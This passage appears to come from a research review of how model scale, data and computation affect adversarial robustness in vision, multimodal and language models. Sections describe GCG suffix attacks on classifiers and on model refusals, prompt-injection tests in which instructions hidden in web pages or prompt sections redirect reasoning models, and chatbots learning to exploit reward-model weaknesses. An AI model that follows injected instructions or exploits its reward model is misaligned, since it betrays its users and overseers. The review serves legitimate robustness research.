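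The source of the images mattered too. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted one line to models trained on images collected automatically from the web and another to models trained on other datasets. At the same number of images, the web-trained models had success rates nearly 7 points higher. Based on these lines, they would need about thirty times as much data to close the gap. Two other CLIP models, both trained on 2 billion images, had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute such gaps to how developers selected the images, but differences in training could also contribute.

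A line fitted through existing models can help someone choose which one to download, but it can't predict the effect of enlarging one of them while keeping everything else the same. The size comparison within DINOv2 comes closer to that experiment because all its versions used the same image collection. The larger versions did better on Zimmerli and colleagues' alterations.

### Larger CLIP models that move more

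The effect of size can reverse even on common corruptions. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far nine kinds of editing and damage, including JPEG compression, blur and noise, move a picture's embedding. For each picture, they found the smallest ball containing the embeddings of several altered versions. The ball's radius is 0 if the embedding never moves, and its maximum is 1.

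The larger CLIP models generally had a larger radius, for both ViTs and ResNets, but the larger DINOv2 model had a smaller radius for every kind of alteration. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training method may be responsible, since CLIP learns from pictures with captions and DINOv2 from pictures alone. However, there were only three pairs of models, and the two CLIP ViTs also divide pictures into patches of different sizes.

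An encoder with a larger radius can still make fewer mistakes. Suppose one encoder's embeddings move by 0.05 and its classes are 0.08 apart, while another's move by 0.10 and its classes are 0.50 apart. The second is less stable by this measure but less likely to confuse the classes. Liu and colleagues showed that a given encoder's accuracy falls as the radius grows. They didn't compare the accuracy of small and large CLIP models on altered pictures, so their result doesn't contradict a finding that larger models make fewer errors.

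### Models that combine images and text

Multimodal models usually pass a picture through an encoder and give the result to a language model. PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion parameters, was the largest of Zimmerli and colleagues' 36 models. Belousov and colleagues attacked only its image encoder, again with changes of up to 3 steps. Under the most damaging attack, PaliGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures fell from 95.9% to 71.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. On questions whose answer is a number, it fell from 72.7% to 32.4%. An attack on the whole model might do more damage.

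Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also report that the performance of models without robust training falls to near zero under visual attacks. One such failure is enough to refute the claim that size alone makes a model robust, even if the models are not otherwise comparable. Randomly transforming the images raised these models' scores to the level of models with robust training. Malik and colleagues present this as a defence against black-box attackers. That limit is necessary because Athalye and colleagues had broken a similar defence with a white-box attack.

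Comparisons between multimodal models rarely isolate the effect of size. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD attacks lowered LLaVA's accuracy by up to 36.0 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 Vision was more stable. The study tentatively attributes this to how Llama connects its image encoder to its language model and to the amount of pre-training data, but a comparison of two models can't establish which of these mattered. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found SigLIP2 more robust than CLIP to natural variations in images, but this compares model families rather than sizes.

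In one comparison within a model family, the larger model was affected more. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) altered pictures to change a model's judgment of whether they were authentic. The average judgment moved by about 1.1 in the 6.7-billion-parameter BLIP2 model and about 0.2 in the 2.7-billion-parameter one. The smaller change may reflect a less capable model, since a model that gives nearly the same judgment to every picture would also move little.

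Commercial multimodal models are even harder to compare by size. Companies often keep parameter counts secret, and outsiders can't compute the models' gradients, so they have to use attacks transferred from other models or built through repeated queries. A low success rate may then mean only that the attack transferred badly.

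## Larger image models trained against attacks

Without adversarial training, image models of every size can fail almost completely under a gradient attack. Increasing model size helps when training includes attacks, as Mądry and colleagues saw when they widened their CIFAR-10 network. Researchers have since asked how much it helps and whether building larger networks could be enough to reach full robustness.

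### The same method at two sizes

RobustBench lists several methods used to train both a small and a large WideResNet, the design behind most CIFAR-10 defences. They include work by Gowal and colleagues (2020 and 2021), Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023). Most of the methods add synthetic images from a generator trained to imitate the dataset. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 from the April 2026 leaderboard.

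| Method and dataset | Added training images | 36 million parameters | 266 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020, CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-10 | 1 million synthetic | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Gowal 2021, CIFAR-10 | 100 million synthetic | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-100 | 1 million synthetic | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| Wang 2023, CIFAR-100 | 50 million synthetic | 38.8% | 42.7% |

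Making the network about seven times as large raised robust accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues also increased the number of layers from 70 to 106, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only another 0.4 points.

Extra training images made a bigger difference than network size. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' large network of 2020 classified 57.1% of attacked images correctly when trained without additional photographs and 65.9% when trained with them. Wang and colleagues got 70.7% from a large network trained with 50 million synthetic images and 67.3% from a small one trained with 20 million, so that gap combines the effects of size and data.

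In April 2026 the best score for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, from a network published in 2024, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. A later entry added a component called MeanSparse to the leading network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that worked around the component lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse's score also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the unmodified network's 42.66%.

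### ImageNet and a billion parameters

In 2019 Xie and Yuille found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks kept gaining robustness up to 638 layers, well past the depth at which ordinary training stops benefiting much. Later classifiers are also more robust when they are larger, but they differ in other ways too. Among the four that Reznik and colleagues compared with human judgments, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% for the ResNet-101 (45 million parameters) to 62.3% for Swin-L (197 million), but the ResNet also had a shorter training schedule than the others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme significantly affect robustness. One of these was replacing the first layer of a transformer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers.

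Wang and Li (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained much larger models with a method called AdvXL. Their largest network, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters. They trained it first on captioned images from the web and then on ImageNet photographs, attacking every image. To reduce the computation, they used mostly small images and attacks of only two or three steps. The network processed 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, about a seventh of the usual number of pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336.

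ViT-g reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The next smaller network, ViT-H, has about 630 million parameters. After the same training, it had the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 69.8%. The extra parameters therefore account for 1.2 points, and most of the improvement over earlier work must come from other differences, such as the web images. For comparison, Swin-L trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, or about 384 million images.

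### Small returns on computation

Larger networks and more images both require more computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to measure what this computation buys. They varied the size from 36 to 266 million parameters, and also the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether a million synthetic images were available. They then took the most robust network at each level of computation and fitted the formula

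robust accuracy = C × FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A network with 60% accuracy would gain 1.4 percentage points. The published exponent is rounded, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The electricity needed for training, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the computation.

A formula of this kind has no upper limit, so it can't be used to predict where progress will stop. Taken literally, it would reach 100% after a further 10²²-fold increase in computation. It describes the two orders of magnitude that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, and even there it leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

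Their results also suggest that model size matters more when there is more training data. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss and on whether the final weights were averaged over the course of training. Adding synthetic images reduced the effect of these choices and increased the effect of size.

Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce one of the results they started from. They carefully checked their code, architecture and settings, but a 266-million-parameter network trained with the published settings reached 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. That gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from ten times the computation, so small differences between networks from different laboratories may reflect unreported details of training. They also had no repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance.

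### A formula for size, data and quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, almost always using each image only once. The images came from seven versions of three generators. They measured image quality with FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when the statistics match exactly. The scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

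After training, they measured each network's loss L on test images. This loss combines errors on clean images with a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's answers. They fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images.

- A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size. The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so ten times as many parameters remove 42% of this term.
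- B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. With B = 9.89 and β = 0.23, ten times as many images remove 41% of it.
- E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. For perfect synthetic data the fit gave E = 0.48.

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and L plateaus at E. Language-model researchers had used the same formula for ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues added data quality by letting B and E depend on FID. For their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, E rises to about 0.56. Even with unlimited images, the loss therefore plateaus at a higher level when the images are slightly imperfect than when they are perfect.

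The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators not used to fit it. It was less accurate for the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, and for small networks trained on large amounts of good data, which did worse than predicted. Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the fit.

### When a larger network is worse

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. Part of the difference is that each adversarial training step here includes ten steps of PGD, so it needs about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. With a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on fewer images.

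The next table applies the fitted values to one such budget, which is enough to train a network with 267 million parameters on 100 million images from the best generator. B is about 7.5 for these images.

| Parameters | Images | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.178 |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
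| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 million | 27 million | 0.046 | 0.147 | 0.194 |

The sum is lowest when the two losses are about equal. Beyond that point, training on fewer images lowers robust accuracy by more than the added parameters raise it. According to the formula, the 79-million-parameter network's robust accuracy is about 0.4 points higher than that of the 267-million-parameter network.

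Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction against the best CIFAR-10 network at the time, the 267-million-parameter network by Wang, Pang and colleagues. They used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and it needs less than a third of the computation to run. Accuracy on clean images was almost equal, at 93.11% for the smaller network and 93.25% for the larger one.

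This doesn't contradict the gains from size in the RobustBench comparisons, where developers mostly kept the images the same and used more computation to train the larger network. Here the total computation was fixed. Size helps if the data and the computation grow with it, and the fit suggests increasing N and D at roughly the same rate when the images are good. When the images are poor, it suggests using more of the computation for parameters, since additional bad images add little.

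An even smaller network may be better for a developer who cares more about the compute needed to run it than to train it. Halving the optimal size and training on more images to make up for it increases training compute by only about 10%.

### The predicted limit near 90%

With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. The network set a record of 73.71% for robust accuracy and reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

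To turn predicted losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

At L = 0.48, the line gives 89.8%. They therefore predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even for an unlimited network with unlimited perfect data. With the best generator they had, the limit would be about 84%.

Getting close to the limit would take an enormous amount of computation. When size and data grow together, ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above E. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, some 700 million times as many as their record network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The published values put the curve at just under 89% for 10³⁰ operations, so this figure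 is best read as the computation needed to come close to human performance.

The plateau is partly an assumption, because any fit with a positive E levels off somewhere and the data determine only the height. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, which gave E = 0.52, or a limit of about 87%. Another weak point is the straight line relating loss to accuracy. It fits the trained networks very well, but the best of them had losses of around 0.7, and at a loss of zero the line would give an impossible accuracy of 126%. It must therefore bend somewhere, perhaps before the loss reaches 0.48. The prediction also applies to only one design and one way of training. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures, which could change every constant in the formula.

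As of April 2026, the highest CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench was still 73.71%, a record that had stood for about two years. This is consistent with slow progress, but it isn't enough to confirm or revise a limit 16 points higher.

### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that networks of this kind have a permanent weakness, or that some of the test questions have no right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the last possibility. AutoAttack had defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group classified each attacked image, marked their confidence as low or high, and afterwards classified the original versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, also classified the attacked images.

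On average, the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the limit the formula predicts.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed their original class. Of these, 39% were deceptive, in that most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

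If an attack changes an image so much that people now see a dog, the corrupted-instance definition still marks the network wrong for answering "dog", because the original label is kept. Attacks used in training can produce such images too, and training on them teaches the network excessive invariance, meaning that it keeps the original label even when the content of the image has changed. After removing the 727 images from the test set, Bartoldson and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 79.49% for their network and 96.46% for people.

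The study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is attainable on this benchmark, but its numbers are rough. Three raters from the team that proposed the limit are too few, and too close to the work, to establish what people in general would see. The attack also doesn't explain all their mistakes, because some of these tiny pictures are hard to recognise even unaltered. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies 85–89% on the originals, depending on whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. They would therefore have misclassified about 300 to 400 of the 2,629 pictures without any attack, compared with about 950 with it.

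The human figure doesn't measure human robustness either, because the attack was designed to fool the network, so people again faced only a transfer attack. Checking the remaining 7,371 images would probably also have revealed some errors, so 90.46% is more likely too high than too low, even as an estimate for these particular images.

The revised benchmark left out invalid images only where the network had failed, so the revision could only raise the network's score. If an attack turned a horse into something like a dog but the network still answered "horse", the image counted as a success and stayed in the test set. The share of invalid images also depends on the network attacked as well as on CIFAR-10. A different network would produce different attacked images, and perhaps more invalid ones if it were more robust. Gaziv and colleagues had found that perturbations from robust networks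 change what people see far more than those from ordinary networks do.

### Robust encoders in multimodal models

Adversarially trained encoders can also protect models that answer in text. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues put several encoders into a version of LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained each combination in the usual way to caption images and answer questions about them, then attacked the images at 8/255 using gradients from the whole model.

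The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions. Captions are scored with CIDEr, which is higher the more a caption resembles those people wrote for the same picture. The scores under attack are for the strongest attack, which works against several correct answers instead of one and retries the images where it failed.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean → attacked | Questions, clean → attacked |
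|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | None | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5% → 0% |
| FARE (ViT-L) | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5% → 14.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6% → 10.1% |
| AdvXL (ViT-g) | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8% → 22.4% |
| AdvXL (ViT-L) | Captioned web images | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |

CLIP, FARE and the last encoder have the same design and size, so the differences between them come from training. FARE's developers kept its output close to CLIP's so that it could replace CLIP in existing models, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust it can become. The smaller AdvXL encoder also did better than the billion-parameter one, which had gone through the additional training on ImageNet and apparently lost some of what it had learned from captions as a result. When the training was the same, size helped a little.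 Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H, which is about twice as large, raised the attacked caption score from 41.6 to 44.2.

Malik and colleagues conclude that captions in the adversarial training matter more than scale. Captions plausibly matter, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of scale. The image-only encoders were trained only on ImageNet, while the AdvXL encoders were trained on billions of web images. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on about as many images as the AdvXL encoders, but without captions.

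They also tried adversarial training on the combined model. With ordinary CLIP as the starting point, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced scores on both tasks to zero. With the smaller AdvXL encoder, it raised question accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5, with a modest loss on clean images. This worked best when they left the encoder unchanged and trained only the language model and the layer connecting the two. When they updated the encoder as well, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1.

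The same models also wrote less toxic text when an attacker combined a perturbed image with a harmful request, although they weren't trained for this. But even the best combination still answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly under the strongest attack, compared with about half on clean images.

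## Size and robustness in language models

Image benchmarks limit the size of an attacker's pixel changes, measured by a norm, so that the picture keeps its true label. Text has no obvious equivalent. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change it slightly, as they could change a pixel's value by 1/255. A single swap can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad".

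Researchers often avoid this problem by letting the attacker add text that should make no difference. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) appended ten tokens to a work email about a failed download. The added words, which begin "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick", are easy to see, but the email still isn't spam. In two of their tasks, they instructed the model to ignore whatever comes after the relevant text, so the addition can't change the correct answer. In the others, they checked a random sample by hand. The spam task is the least clear-cut, because a string of unrelated words is arguably a reason to suspect an email.

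These tests use the corrupted-instance definition, with a limit on the number of added tokens in place of a pixel budget. Howe and colleagues report attack success rates, counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy and a success rate of 20% therefore has a robust accuracy of 0.99 × 0.80, or 79%. We can still ask the same questions about size as we do for images, with and without adversarial training, but the percentages aren't comparable because ten added tokens and a pixel budget of 8/255 have no common scale. Limited eyesight can't explain these errors either, since anyone can read the added words and see that they are irrelevant.

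### Changing the numbers inside the model

Before processing a token further, a language model turns it into a list of d numbers, its activations. Unlike tokens, these can change continuously, as pixel values can. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered the activations of the first a tokens in a prompt. He used gradients to find changes that would make the model continue with a particular sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence he could force in half of his attempts was roughly

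t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling one input token's activations. Fort also expressed this in bits. One token's activations hold 16d bits, because each number has 16, and choosing one output token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits, or about 15.6. The number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit is therefore

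χ = 16d / (κ · log₂ V)

The table shows five of the eight models he tested. Pythia is a family of openly available models in many sizes, and Phi-1 is a Microsoft model.

| Model | Parameters | Activations per token (d) | Output tokens controlled (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
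| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

Within Pythia, χ stayed between 15 and 25 across a 40-fold increase in model size, with no clear trend. Larger models have more activations per token, so an attacker who controls one token's activations can usually control more of the output. When Fort let the attack change only some of the activations, its control shrank in proportion. Other factors also matter, because Phi-1 has as many activations per token as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but the attack controlled only a third as many output tokens.

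Replacing whole tokens gave an attacker far less control than changing activations. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight tokens to force a single output token, which is about 200 times less control per token. A prediction based on counting bits gave a factor of about 500, which is 2.6 times too high. Fort suggests that converting text to tokens is in some sense a powerful defence, because it leaves the attacker so few dimensions to change. Multimodal models can lose that protection when they insert an image directly as activations.

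Fort set no limit on the size of the changes, and he measured how much of the output an attacker can control rather than how far an input is from the nearest adversarial example. His results therefore aren't directly comparable with results for small image perturbations, but they support the idea that vulnerability depends on how many dimensions the attacker controls.

### Text classifiers without a defence

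Howe and colleagues tested size more directly. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and models from the more capable Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the model's last layer with one that chooses between two classes, then trained the model on 20,000 examples.

| Task | Question | Clean accuracy, smallest → largest Pythia |
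|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% → 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% → 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% → 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% → 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% → 96.0% |

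The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens and improves them in steps. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, so the attack can't try them all. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements, tests a sample of them and keeps the best. Howe and colleagues also used BEAST, which doesn't need gradients, and an attack that tries random tokens. They ran GCG for ten steps on some tasks and two on others, so its success rates can't be compared between tasks.

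The effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

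Better performance on a task does not seem to be enough to make larger models more robust. Robustness improved with size on IMDB, where clean accuracy rose by 9 points, but not on WordLength, where clean accuracy rose by 8 points.

More computation helped the attacker much more consistently. If ρ is the success rate and k the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = m · log₁₀(k) + b

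If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the slope m is 1, ten times the computation raises the success rate to 9%, and a hundred times raises it to 50%. If m is 0.5, a hundred times the computation raises it only to 9%. Larger models often had smaller slopes, so extra computation helped the attacker less. But size hardly affected the slope for Pythia under GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and larger models had steeper slopes under BEAST on Spam.

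Each attack step also takes more compute on a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the refusals of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that larger models took more compute to attack. Final success rates stayed similar across model sizes (94–99%) for two kinds of attack but fell from 99% to 73% for a third.

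### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Unlike in most image classifiers, accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

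Larger models needed fewer rounds of training on attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more. The image scaling laws similarly showed that a smaller network can be the better choice when computation is limited. Models that were more robust at the start kept their advantage but did not increase it.

Size helped most clearly when the attack differed from the one used in training. The models had trained with the harmful string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When they put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, though they ran that test only once for each model. Training on random strings reduced GCG's success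 against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Larger models may generalise better, but they still need to train on a strong attack.

### If both sides add computation

To compare attacker and defender, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot the relationship is close to a line, which means that

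attack computation needed ∝ (adversarial training computation)^s

If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their computation whenever the defender did to keep the same success rate. In these tests s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's computation can grow more slowly than the defender's. With s = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in training computation would require only a tenfold increase in attack computation. The exponent was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

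For the same amount of adversarial training, an attacker needed more computation to succeed against a larger model. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if models keep growing and the trend continues.

If we count computation in operations, part of such a shift follows from model size alone. A model c times as large needs about c times as many operations per step, for both attacker and defender. Even if neither needed more steps, the attack computation needed for a given amount of training computation would rise by a factor of c^(1−s). With s = 0.5, a model 100 times as large would take ten times as much computation to attack. The extra computation is a real obstacle for the attacker, but it doesn't mean that the larger model is harder to fool at each step.

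The comparison also leaves out the compute the defender needs to pretrain the larger model. On the other hand, the defender trains once, while the attacker's compute is measured for a single input. The results therefore show only how each side's compute grows for these classifiers and attacks, not which side would use more in practice.

### Reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

Developers also use language models to score text. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model has weaknesses, the chatbot can learn to exploit them during training, even if nobody intends an attack.

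In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which, as far as they know, had no adversarial training. In one attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted a success if the score went up. This attack succeeded more often as model size increased. In other attacks, they edited a worse answer step by step to try to make it score higher than the better one. Based on both the success rates and the number of edits required, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

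Three models are too few to establish that the middle size is best, and they started from different versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models. But all three were trained on the same 26 million comparisons of answers, and the larger models were still not consistently more robust, so a larger reward model isn't automatically safer.

Tamber and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The first three could use up to 512 editing steps.

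| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen using gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Even where the success rate barely changed, the attacker needed more steps, with the average for plausible word swaps rising from 49 to 83. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues also found that a small attack budget can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as in the image evaluations.

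### More computation for each answer

A developer can also use more computation when a model answers, without making the model larger. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks without being trained against them.

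In the simplest tasks, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. For a fixed level of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose at first, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate to zero in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

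They also let an attacker optimise activations directly, as Fort had done. The optimised vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of normal ones. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all of these tests, but enough unrestricted vectors still raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%.

One test used images perturbed within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A version of o1 that accepts images classified more of them correctly when it reasoned for longer, but it also improved on the unaltered originals. The perturbations came from an attack on Bard, a Google chatbot, so the test used only a transfer attack.

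Zaremba and colleagues report three exceptions to the general benefit.

- When a policy was ambiguous, longer reasoning often didn't help, because the attacker could find a request that didn't clearly break the rules.
- Some attacks made the model reason less, which left it more vulnerable. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning could be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

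The last result shows that more computation can help on average without helping on every input. It doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, since a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation at inference helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training, should therefore gain the most. In its experiments, chain-of-thought reasoning and other simple ways of using more computation greatly increased robustness, but only in models that were already robust enough. On this account, even light fine-tuning on attacked data would make extra computation at inference more effective.
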